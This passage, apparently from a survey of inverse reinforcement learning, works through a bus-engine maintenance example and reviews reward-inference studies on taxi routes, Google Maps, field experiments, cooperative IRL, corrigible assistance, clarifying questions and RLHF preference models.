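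Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, present something close to a factored version of inverse soft Q-learning. Their method, MIFQ, trains a team of agents to imitate an expert team. It computes a local value and a local reward from each agent's local soft Q-function, and two mixing networks combine the local values and rewards into team totals. The networks' weights depend on the global state, so the totals needn't be plain sums. Bui and colleagues prove that the training objective stays convex in the local Q-functions if the mixing networks are convex and their outputs never decrease when a local input rises. They report that MIFQ outperformed other imitation methods in all their test environments, including a difficult version of StarCraft.

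MIFQ is designed for imitation, and doing well at a game doesn't show that the local rewards are right. Its agents also act independently once trained. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the name *Individual-Global-Optimal* for the assumption that the best joint policy is a product of individual ones. According to the paper, agents who need to coordinate may each improve their local values yet make the team worse off.

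With the shared mechanic, for example, the owner replaces each engine with probability 34% when both are worn. Two independent agents with these probabilities would try to replace both engines 12% of the time, which is impossible. They would replace neither 43% of the time, but the owner does so only 32% of the time.

### A prior over scopes

All these adaptations assume that the observer knows the scopes. A Bayesian observer can instead put a prior on the scopes and infer from the record which engines interact. Ross and Pineau (2008) do this for transitions in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*. They consider a prior on dependency graphs proportional to β^E, where E is the number of links and β is between 0 and 1, so each extra link lowers a graph's prior probability. A Markov chain then moves between graphs by adding, deleting or reversing links. The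 approach performed well on networks of computers like Guestrin's, in problems with thousands of states.

The same prior could apply to pairs of engines in the reward. Twenty engines form 190 pairs, so there are 2^190, or about 10^57, possible sets of pairwise terms. With β = 0.1, the posterior would favour including a pair only if doing so made the owner's choices more than ten times as probable, averaged over the pair's possible weights.

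The difficulty is the amount of computation each comparison requires. For transitions, Ross and Pineau have a formula for the probability of the data under any graph, which only requires counting how often each outcome followed each combination of causes. There is no such formula for rewards. Each change in the reward changes the owner's plans, so the observer has to solve the fleet's decision problem again, at least approximately. ValueWalk instead proposes values and calculates rewards from them, but for the fleet, the proposed values would have to produce an additive reward in a million states. A practical sampler would probably need both an approximate value function and a short list of candidate pairs, such as buses that share a route.

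### What an additive reward settles

An additive reward reduces computation and also removes most of the ambiguity in the reward. For an unrestricted reward, potential shaping leaves one free number per state, or 1,048,576 for the fleet. If engines wear independently and the observer knows that the reward is additive, only 21 remain. This argument is derived here rather than taken from a published theorem, but it applies Rolland and colleagues' observation that the remaining ambiguity is whatever shaping the features can express.

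Suppose two additive rewards produce the same softmax behaviour. Their difference is a shaping term, γE[h(x')|x,a] − h(x), and it has to be additive too. Consider the action of replacing nothing, which is available in every state. Rearranging gives

h(x) = γE[h(x')|x, replace nothing] + a sum of single-engine terms

Let g be the additive function closest to h, and let δ be the largest difference between them in any state. Because engines wear independently, the expected next value of g is also a sum of single-engine terms. Averaging can't increase a difference, so E[h(x')] is also within δ of an additive function. By the equation, h is then within γδ of an additive function. But δ was the smallest possible distance, so δ ≤ γδ. Since γ is below 1, δ must be zero, and h is therefore additive.

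An additive potential for the fleet has 21 dimensions, one for a constant and one per engine for the difference between worn and new. All 21 remain when the reward must be additive, because shaping with an additive potential keeps the reward additive. The result also holds when the engines share a mechanic, since the proof uses only the action that replaces no engines.

An example with two engines shows how an interaction in the potential can be detected in the reward. The potential is 1 when both engines are worn and 0 otherwise. If the owner replaces nothing, shaping adds 0.225 to the reward when both engines are new, 0.45 when one is worn and −0.1 when both are worn. If the shaping term were additive across the two identical engines, the first and last numbers would sum to twice the middle one, but they sum to 0.125 rather than 0.90.

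If we also know that replacing each engine costs the same whether it is new or worn, the potential can't differ between that engine's two conditions. The total reward is then determined up to an added constant, which affects no prediction.

This gain depends on the assumption being true. Suppose two buses serve the same route, each with its own mechanic, and the owner bears an extra cost of 1 in any period when both run with worn engines. The owner then keeps a worn engine 50.8% of the time when the other engine is new and 41.4% of the time when the other is worn. An observer who fits an additive reward infers a running cost of 1.15 and a replacement cost of 2.00. The extra cost is averaged into the running cost, and the observer expects the owner to keep both engines 22% of the time when both are worn, but the owner does so 11% of the time.

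In this case, the observer can detect the error from the record. If each engine has its own mechanic, an additive reward implies that the owner treats each engine independently given the state, so any dependence between treatments contradicts it. But a shared mechanic also produces dependence, so the observer has to know which joint actions are possible before attributing the dependence to the reward.

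### Testing rewards instead of listing them

Learning the whole feasible set, instead of picking one reward from it, can be impractical even in a problem with a lot of structure. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows this for linear MDPs, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a short list of known features. The number of observations of the demonstrator needed to learn the feasible set accurately grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the observer can ask what the demonstrator would do in any chosen state. The dependence on the number of states disappears if the observer already knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

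The theorem doesn't apply directly to the fleet, which isn't a linear MDP with a short feature list, because its transition probabilities are products over engines. But the theorem does show that the feasible set can be hard to learn even when the reward is written with a few features.

Lazzati and colleagues propose testing candidate rewards one at a time with a softer standard. They measure how incompatible a reward r is with the demonstrations by how much the demonstrator would lose under it:

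C(r) = (best achievable value under r) − (demonstrator's value under r)

Rewards in the feasible set have C(r) = 0. In their example, someone slightly prefers a muffin (worth 1) to a cake (0.99) and hates the soup (−1), so they eat the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has C = 0.01. One that gives −1 to both and 1 to the soup has C = 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards without distinguishing how wrong they are.

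Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment to estimate the best achievable value under a candidate reward, and uses the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's value. It accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. In a linear MDP with d features and H periods, it needs on the order of H³d/ε² demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. They leave experiments to later work.

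Compatibility doesn't identify the reward, because someone who always eats the muffin reveals nothing about the rewards of the cake and the soup. For example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has C = 0.01, although it makes the soup the best choice.

To apply the test to a factored model with an additive reward, the observer can estimate the demonstrator's value from the record as a weighted sum of local counts. Finding the best achievable value requires planning, but the factored linear program gives an approximation that is never too low, because the true value is the smallest one that satisfies the program's constraints. Using this approximation can therefore overstate the demonstrator's loss but not understate it. Apart from sampling error, a reward that passes the approximate test would also pass the exact one. In the fleet with all engines new,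 the approximate test would overstate the loss by 0.64.

### How much data a factored model needs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm that works for all MDPs needs time at least proportional to the number of states times the number of actions before it can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. For the fleet with one mechanic, that product is about 22 million. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) proves that if the learner knows how the problem factors, the total reward it loses while learning can grow polynomially in the number of parameters of the factored model. The fleet's transitions have only 80 such parameters.

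Unlike an inverse learner, their learner sees its rewards. For maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards, the nearest result is the 1/n rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. They call the constant in front of 1/n the effective dimension. If the transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, it equals the number of reward weights times the noise scale, and they prove that no estimator can do much better. With σ = 1, a fleet with separate costs for each engine has an effective dimension of 40. If all engines share two costs, it is 2, so the observer can reach the same squared error with a twentieth of the demonstrations.

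Engines wear out at random, and the effective dimension can be larger than the number of weights when transitions are random. It can be very large if some combination of weights hardly affects behaviour. The number of states doesn't appear in the result, but the method still has to plan, so needing little data doesn't make the computation feasible.

### The closest direct test

No published experiment seems to test whether these adapted methods recover a known additive reward in a factored MDP whose parts compete for a shared resource. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. A restless bandit is a set of independent small MDPs, called arms, with a limit on how many the planner can act on in each period. The fleet with one mechanic is a restless bandit with 20 arms and a limit of one.

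The WHIRL method handles the limit with the Whittle index. An engine's index is the subsidy, paid to the owner each time the engine is left alone, at which the owner no longer cares whether the mechanic replaces it. In the engine example with perfectly optimal choices, the index is 0.64 for a worn engine and −2 for a new one, so the mechanic should go to a worn engine first. The planner can compute each index from one arm, so the work grows in proportion to the number of arms. WHIRL turns the indices into action probabilities with a smooth version of "pick the K arms with the highest indices", and adjusts the rewards by gradient ascent to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

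Jain and colleagues first tested WHIRL on simulated experts with random rewards and transitions. With two arms, WHIRL matched the expert's policy better than maximum-entropy and Bayesian baselines. The baselines' running time grew exponentially, and they became unusable beyond six arms. With 50, 100 and 200 arms and a limit of 20 actions, WHIRL came close to the expert's policy from only three trajectories.

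These tests compare policies, so they don't show that the inferred rewards were right. The expert also chose by the smoothed index rule that WHIRL assumes. An owner who solves the joint problem and then chooses by softmax would behave somewhat differently, and the tests don't measure how that would affect the inferred reward.

The second part of the study used records from Armman, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its staff could make 71 calls a week among 2,127 women in Mumbai to encourage them to keep listening. No expert could demonstrate a whole schedule on this scale, so Jain and colleagues edited the past records to follow general instructions, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk women. WHIRL then inferred rewards from the edited records.

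In simulations, the inferred rewards moved calls towards high-risk women as intended. They also spread the calls more evenly than rewards chosen by hand: 7 of 597 high-risk women had no chance of a call under WHIRL's rewards, compared with 388 under the hand-chosen ones. The effect on listening was often small. For example, one instruction, which limited how many calls could move each week, raised calls to high-risk women by 18% and their listening by 0.3%. There is no true reward to compare the inferred rewards with, so these results show that the method can carry out an instruction at scale but provide little evidence about inferring what someone wants from their choices.

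An experiment to compare these methods could start with ten engines that have different running and replacement costs. With one mechanic, this fleet has 1,024 states and 11 actions, so a computer can solve the soft Bellman equation exactly and simulate an owner whose costs are known. The experiment would run each method on the same records and vary the number of mechanics, the length of the record, and whether two buses on the same route carry an extra joint cost. Exact maximum likelihood would be the best baseline, and fitting each engine separately would be the most naive.

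The score should be the error in the reward after removing the additive potentials, which behaviour alone cannot determine. A second score should measure the loss when a planner uses the inferred reward after engines become more durable or the owner hires another mechanic. If a method's error keeps falling as the record grows, its approximations are harmless. If the error levels off above that of exact maximum likelihood, the approximations cause the remaining gap.

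The researchers could repeat the test with 200 identical engines to see whether that loss grows with the size of the fleet. The full problem would have 2^200 states, but the owner's decisions would depend only on how many engines are worn, so an MDP with 201 states would still give the exact answer. The input to the methods being tested wouldn't include the fact that the engines are identical.

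## Rewards estimated from records of human choices

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward and can score a method against it. They can't directly observe a real person's reward, so studies of human choices need other checks. In the engine example, an observer could infer the reward from part of the record and test whether it predicts the rest. They could also wait until the price or durability of engines changes and test whether the inferred reward predicts how the owner responds. Or they could compare the inferred running cost with outside evidence, such as repair bills or the owner's account.

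A reward can pass one of these checks and fail another. Using log π(a|s) as the reward would predict the held-back record perfectly, but it would not predict how choices change when engines last longer. Lazzati and Metelli draw a similar distinction between three uses of what an observer infers: imitating people, predicting what they do in a new environment, and judging how much they value some behaviour. They prove that when the observer is inferring attitudes to risk, choosing arbitrarily among the explanations that fit can cause large errors in all three.

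### Bus engines in Madison

The engine example simplifies a real case. Rust's 1987 study used ten years of monthly records for 104 buses in Madison, Wisconsin, where Harold Zurcher managed maintenance. The state was the mileage since the last engine replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles, and each month Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it. The reward included a replacement cost and a running cost, which in one version rose in proportion to mileage. Running costs included the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down, so Rust could check only part of the estimate against repair bills.

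With a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, Rust estimated the replacement cost at 9.76 in units of noise. An engine with 200,000 miles on it cost about 0.11 more per month to run than a new one, or roughly 1% of the replacement cost. This share rose to 38% when Rust set the discount factor to zero, because a manager who ignored the future would replace an engine only if it were very expensive to run that month.

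The patient and short-sighted explanations fit the record equally well in the two-state example, but in Rust's data the record is about 600 times as probable under the patient explanation as under the short-sighted one. This evidence depends on the assumption that running costs rise linearly with mileage. If each mileage could have its own running cost, both explanations would again fit equally well.

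Rust then calculated how many engines the company would replace at other prices, and we can do the same for the two-state engine. If the replacement cost rises by 50%, the patient owner's replacements fall from 31 to 22 per 100 periods. The short-sighted explanation from earlier, with a running cost of 1.87 and a noise scale of 1.29, predicts a fall from 31 to 21. An observer could therefore forecast demand well and still be wrong about whether the owner plans ahead.

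### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tracked 25 taxi drivers by GPS for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They discarded trips that were very short, circular or noisy, fitted the reward to 20% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403 trips. The states are more than 300,000 road segments, the actions are the possible moves from one segment to the next, and each trip ends at a known destination. The reward is linear in 22 features, which measure the miles driven on each kind of road and count each kind of turn. The weights are the same for all drivers and destinations.

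The table compares each model's predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax on the ordinary Q, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The 79% is an average share of distance, although Rawat and Rust summarise the result as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. The model predicted nearly the whole route on only 53% of trips, which is still ten percentage points better than assuming that drivers take the fastest route.

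This tests slightly more than whether old behaviour repeats, because the same weights have to work for different destinations. It doesn't test what drivers would do if the road network changed, or show that the routes are good ones to recommend, which was one of the aims. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted navigation devices to suggest the routes an efficient taxi driver would take, but they found the quality of a recommendation difficult to assess and evaluated predictions instead.

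### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used the same kind of model on a network of about 200 million states. They trained it on 110 million trips by people navigating with the app, and tested it on trips from other dates in the same two weeks. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, and the type and surface of the road. The largest version of the reward has 360 million parameters and adds a neural network's output to a separate term for every road segment.

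The reported improvement in route quality is 16–24% relative to a baseline with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Quality is measured by how often the highest-reward route is exactly the one the person took. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| How the route is chosen | Cars, test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities | Cars, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
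| Shortest predicted time | 40.3 | 45.1 | 38.9 |
| Predicted time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| Inferred linear reward | 45.5 | 49.4 | – |
| Inferred neural-network reward | 46.3 | 50.0 | – |
| Inferred reward for each segment | 49.3 | 54.1 | – |
| Network plus segment rewards | 50.3 | 55.6 | 49.6 |

For cars worldwide, the 16% improvement is therefore a gain of about seven percentage points. The average overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose by less, from 69% to 72%. For two-wheelers, the hand-tuned penalties did slightly worse than choosing the fastest route.

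Most of the gain comes from the separate segment rewards, and some of these have little to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model gave that segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty caused by the mistaken marking. This improves directions, but someone who interpreted the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers like that segment.

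Google recorded the trips while people were receiving directions, so some people probably followed a suggested route they would not have chosen on their own. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

The assumed model of choice made much less difference than the form of the reward. With the largest reward, softmax on the ordinary Q matched 49.9% of car trips in the test cities and maximum entropy matched 50.1%. The best result, 50.3%, came from a mixture of the two, in which drivers weigh all routes for a limited number of steps and assume the best route after that. But similar predictions don't imply similar rewards, as the engine example showed for two of these choice models.

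### Daily activities

The features that matter in choosing a route are fairly obvious, but it is harder to say in advance what makes one way of spending a day better than another. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies neural networks to a travel survey from Singapore. It divides the day into short intervals, for example 15 minutes. The state records the time, the current activity, how long it has lasted, how many activities the person has done and how long they have been away from home. An action is the next activity, such as work, shopping or travel. Adversarial IRL learns a policy and a reward, which both also depend on personal characteristics such as age and income.

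To make the policy easier to interpret, Liang and colleagues use knowledge distillation, training a simpler model to reproduce the network's choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe the simpler model's coefficients as preference parameters, but the coefficients summarise the policy rather than the reward, so they also reflect what each choice leads to later, as the engine owner's log odds do. They can show which circumstances go with which activities and how groups differ, but not what people value.

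Liang and colleagues interpret the reward network separately, by calculating short-term rewards and the long-term returns of whole activity patterns. The returns are less informative than they may appear. Transitions in this model are deterministic, so under softmax choice with σ = 1 and no discounting,

log P(whole day) = total reward of the day − V(start of the day)

Of two days that start in the same state, the one that the policy makes more probable always has the higher return. Finding that common patterns have high returns is therefore not independent evidence that people prefer them. Short-term rewards are more informative about individual activities, but potential shaping still leaves them ambiguous, because AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action.

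### Readers of serial fiction

An anchor action can remove this ambiguity. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) study people who decide after each episode of a story whether to continue, which may require payment or a wait. The state includes the text of the episodes, processed by a neural network, and the method allows for unrecorded differences between readers. Rawat and Rust explain that leaving the story serves as the anchor, with a reward of zero and no further value afterward.

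This makes the anchor calculation unusually simple. With σ = 1, the value of being at a given point in the story is

V(s) = −log π(leave|s)

and the reward for continuing is

r(s,continue) = log π(continue|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Suppose 10% of readers leave after an episode and γ is 0.9. The reward for continuing now is 0.75 if 20% will leave after the next episode, but −0.50 if only 5% will. The same 10% rate can therefore occur when readers enjoy what they are about to read, or when they are putting up with a weak or expensive episode to reach a better one.

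The calculation goes wrong if the value of leaving changes over time. When a popular rival story comes out, more readers will leave, and the observer will mistake the rival's appeal for a fault in the story they left.

### Forecasting a field experiment

A field experiment is a much harder test of a model than a held-back part of the same record. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that fitted a model to the control group, then used it to forecast how the treatment group would respond to the change being tested. They report that the forecasts were accurate in both studies.

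Todd and Wolpin's 2006 study concerned PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The programme began in randomly selected villages, so any later difference between these villages and the others was due to the programme or to chance. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents repeatedly decide whether each child should go to school and whether to have another child, taking the future into account. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model without data from after the programme started, and its forecasts of the effects on schooling were close to the effects measured in the experiment.

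No family in the estimation data had received the subsidy, so a model that only copied the families' behavior would have predicted no effect. The reward model could predict one because a child who attends school gives up the chance to earn a wage, and wages varied. Paying a family for attendance is similar to reducing the wage their child gives up, so the variation in wages provided evidence about how parents trade schooling against money.

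The forecast could still have failed if parents had not trusted the programme to pay, or had treated a payment for schooling differently from a child's wage. Its success is evidence against modelling mistakes of this kind.

But a subsidy is also one of the easier changes to predict, because potential shaping doesn't affect the forecast, and even a wrong assumption about planning may make it only slightly less accurate. The table applies the patient and short-sighted explanations of the engine owner's record to two possible experiments. The last column gives the number of decisions about worn engines that an observer would need to tell the explanations apart by two standard errors.

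| Change | Worn engines kept, patient owner | Worn engines kept, short-sighted owner | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 0.5 for each replacement | 44% | 43% | About 10,000 |
| Wear probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 42% | 52.5% | About 90 |

The short-sighted owner doesn't care how long a new engine will last, so greater durability doesn't change the owner's choices. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations with far fewer observations if they run an experiment that changes the transitions. For schooling, they could test a model's forecast of what happens when extra teaching makes it easier for children to pass each grade.

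According to Rawat and Rust, the model that Lee and colleagues fitted to the control group in the experiment with readers predicted the change in the treatment group's behaviour. Economists usually choose a few features in advance. The result is important because a more flexible network could in principle fit the control group's habits without learning how readers would respond to anything new.

They also used the model to compare pricing policies in simulations. Giving free access to readers who are willing to pay a lot can help them get through weaker episodes and increase their later purchases. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raises revenue without driving readers away. Some of these recommendations depend more heavily on the anchor than others. A lower price changes the reward for continuing by a known amount, but letting readers wait for a free episode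 also changes when they can read on, so forecasting its effect requires accurate values for later episodes.

Driving data provide weaker evidence about how well estimated rewards predict choices when conditions change. When Barnes and colleagues applied rewards estimated in one region to another, accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but local differences in road conditions or map quality could also explain it. A road closure would be a cleaner test because the same people, with the same preferences, would have to choose new routes.

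Rawat and Rust also cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who found that inferred rewards guided automated vehicles well in situations absent from the training data. The rewards were therefore useful for training a vehicle, but the original drivers might not have behaved the same way. Agents can perform as well as people while behaving differently. In a 2021 study that Rawat and Rust also cite, racing agents with a hand-designed reward for lap time matched human speeds but controlled the car in a fundamentally different way.

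### Asking people what they prefer

If an inferred reward describes what people want, it should agree with evidence that was not used to estimate it. Laboratory tasks can provide such evidence because the experimenter sets the payment for each outcome. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Mu and colleagues that traced suboptimal choices in laboratory experiments to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. An observer who assumed correct beliefs could mistake such choices for unusual preferences. Tennis serves also allow researchers to separate beliefs from preferences, because the aim is known.

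Before fitting their model, Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. The table groups their answers about five driving situations.

| Situation | Dislike | Don't care | Like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate or highway | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Driving above the speed limit | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Exploring an unfamiliar area | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Stuck behind a slow driver | 18 | 3 | 0 |
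| Longer route with no stops | 4 | 3 | 14 |

The answers about unfamiliar areas show how estimating one reward for everyone can mislead. The average is close to indifference, but 17 of the 21 students had a preference. Preferences also varied with the time of day and after snow when the students chose between labelled routes on familiar journeys. On one journey, no route was the favourite of more than eight students in any of these conditions, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice at least once. The 22 features in the taxi model include neither the time nor the weather, so its weights average over such changes.

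The survey helped motivate the model, but it can't be used to check the estimated weights because the students weren't the taxi drivers. A direct comparison would require surveying the drivers whose routes the researchers recorded. This would be fairly easy because Ziebart and colleagues express the weights in seconds of driving. For example, each additional road segment counts as 1.4 extra seconds, on top of the effect of its other features. Researchers could ask the drivers how much longer they would drive to avoid a hard left turn, then compare the answers with the model's estimate for that turn.

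A mismatch between stated and inferred preferences would still need interpreting. A driver might say that left turns are worth avoiding but keep making them out of habit, or because they don't know another route. The inferred penalty for left turns would then be too low. Or the driver might find it hard to quantify the inconvenience, in which case the record of their choices could be the better guide. Showing the driver both routes with their travel times and asking which they would take would help distinguish a lack of information from a difference in preference.

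## Inferred rewards as objectives for AI systems

If an inferred penalty for left turns is wrong, forecasts of drivers' routes become slightly less accurate. A machine that plans its own routes with that penalty has a further problem, because it picks the option with the highest estimated reward from all those it can find, including ones that no recorded driver faced. An option can come out on top because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where there are no data.

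Suppose a machine takes over the maintenance of the buses and has to choose one of 20 schedules. The owner has used ten of them, which are equally good, and the machine can estimate their values from the owner's records with a standard error of 0.1. The other ten are new and all worse by 1, but the machine has to extrapolate their values, with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the machine picks the schedule with the highest estimate, it chooses one of the worse schedules about 73% of the time. Testing the estimates on more of the owner's records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the new schedules don't appear in them.

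One response is to keep the person involved, so that the machine goes on learning about the reward while it acts.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see two flaws in the simple plan of inferring a person's reward and then maximising it. First, the machine would adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that learns from watching people that they want coffee in the morning should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself. Second, IRL assumes the person acts as if the machine weren't there, which rules out the person teaching it.

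"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models reward inference as a game between a person and a machine that act in the same MDP. Both receive the reward r(s,a_H,a_R;θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the machine's. Only the person knows the reward parameter θ. The machine starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it observes the person's actions. Because the two share a reward, both can do better if the person's actions teach the machine about θ.

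In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and a machine starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

| | Doing the task as well as possible | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes | 2 staples | 1 of each |
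| Value of the person's items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Machine's average estimate of θ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Machine makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the machine's items | 45.9 | 50.0 |

By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1. An expert who ignored the machine would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A person who takes the machine into account compares 51, the total from mixing, with 92(1 − θ), the total from staples alone, and 92θ, the total from paperclips alone. Mixing is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total by only 0.4%, because most people in this example have a clear preference that an ordinary demonstration already conveys.

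The benefit was clearer in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. The machine used maximum-entropy IRL, and the simulated person either went straight to the best place or chose a path that showed the machine several good places. After the second kind of demonstration, the machine estimated the reward better and behaved better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert demonstrations.

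Finding the best pair of policies is hard. The game reduces to a partially observable MDP, a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor by exploiting the person's knowledge of the full state, including θ. Their method also doesn't require the person to be rational. But according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), finding the best equilibrium is still intractable in general.

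### When the person can't correct the machine

Without teaching, a person may have no way to correct a machine that uses ordinary IRL. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape B.

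If the person wants A and places a block at the side, the robot's probability for A rises from b to 2b/(1+b), because someone who wanted B would place it there half the time. A starting probability of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot completes B. Placing the block on top would make B even more likely. Whenever b is below one third, the person can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

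Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that people choose actions partly for what they convey. Someone who wanted B would place the block on top, where it can't be misunderstood, so the robot infers that a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game.

One objection is that people may not be teaching. Suppose A has a prior probability of 20%, and people who want B place the block at the side half the time without thinking about the robot. The robot that expects teaching then builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, while the ordinary robot does so 20% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. In this example, people who learn how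 their robot interprets actions can always get the shape they want, which is impossible with the ordinary robot.

### Assistance with realistic goals

Most early experiments had about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1, so each of the more than 10^400 possible houses defines a different reward.

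Standard reinforcement learning barely helped, because early in training most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates inference from planning. A neural network predicts the house and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

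Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of help. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1 out of 5, the one trained by imitation 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero's assistant often removed the rest.

The model of human choice made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models, including one close to softmax choice. The near-softmax model had an average log loss of 12.2 on real players' actions, compared with 1.9 for the best model trained to imitate people. The two models that assumed people were roughly maximising reward also produced the worst assistants, while the best assistants came from models that combined imitation with some planning. These results are strong evidence against using softmax as a complete model of people in a long task, but they don't show how accurate it is for simpler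 choices.

### When to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the machine can learn nothing more, it should maximise the average reward under its beliefs. In the engine example, the posterior probabilities of running costs of 0.5, 1 and 2 after 20 observations were 33%, 57% and 10%, with a known replacement cost of 2. The average running cost is 0.94, so the machine should replace worn engines. If the true cost is 0.5, however, replacing them loses 2.12 compared with never replacing them. Asking the owner for the true cost would therefore gain 0.33 × 2.12, or 0.70, on average, so the machine should ask whenever the question costs the owner less than that.

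*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to language models. Its method, REVOIR, lists possible meanings of a request, simulates how a user who meant each one would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. The question that reduces uncertainty the most isn't always the one that improves the result the most, because some uncertainty doesn't affect what the assistant should do.

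On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often answered first and waited for corrections. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they reasoned more. Other language models simulated the users in these tests, and they may answer more clearly and patiently than people do.

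### Learning from comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual model of these judgements is

P(person prefers 1 to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_2 − R_1))

where R_1 and R_2 are the total rewards of the two responses. This is softmax choice between two options, and developers fit the reward by maximum likelihood, as in IRL. The inference is the same but the evidence is different, because the person judges behaviour instead of producing it. People can therefore provide evidence about tasks they can't do themselves.

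In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt that people choose between segments of behaviour by comparing total rewards. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. They propose that people instead compare regret, the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the segment, where both values assume optimal behaviour afterwards.

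The two models can predict opposite preferences over a single period. Suppose someone compares keeping a worn engine with replacing it. Under the total-reward model, keeping is better by 1, so the person prefers keeping 73% of the time. Under the regret model, replacing is better by 0.24, so the person prefers replacing 56% of the time.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between short segments in a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total-reward model, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that matched people's interests better. The transitions were deterministic, so the test doesn't show how people judge a good decision with an unlucky outcome. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do when they know little about the task.

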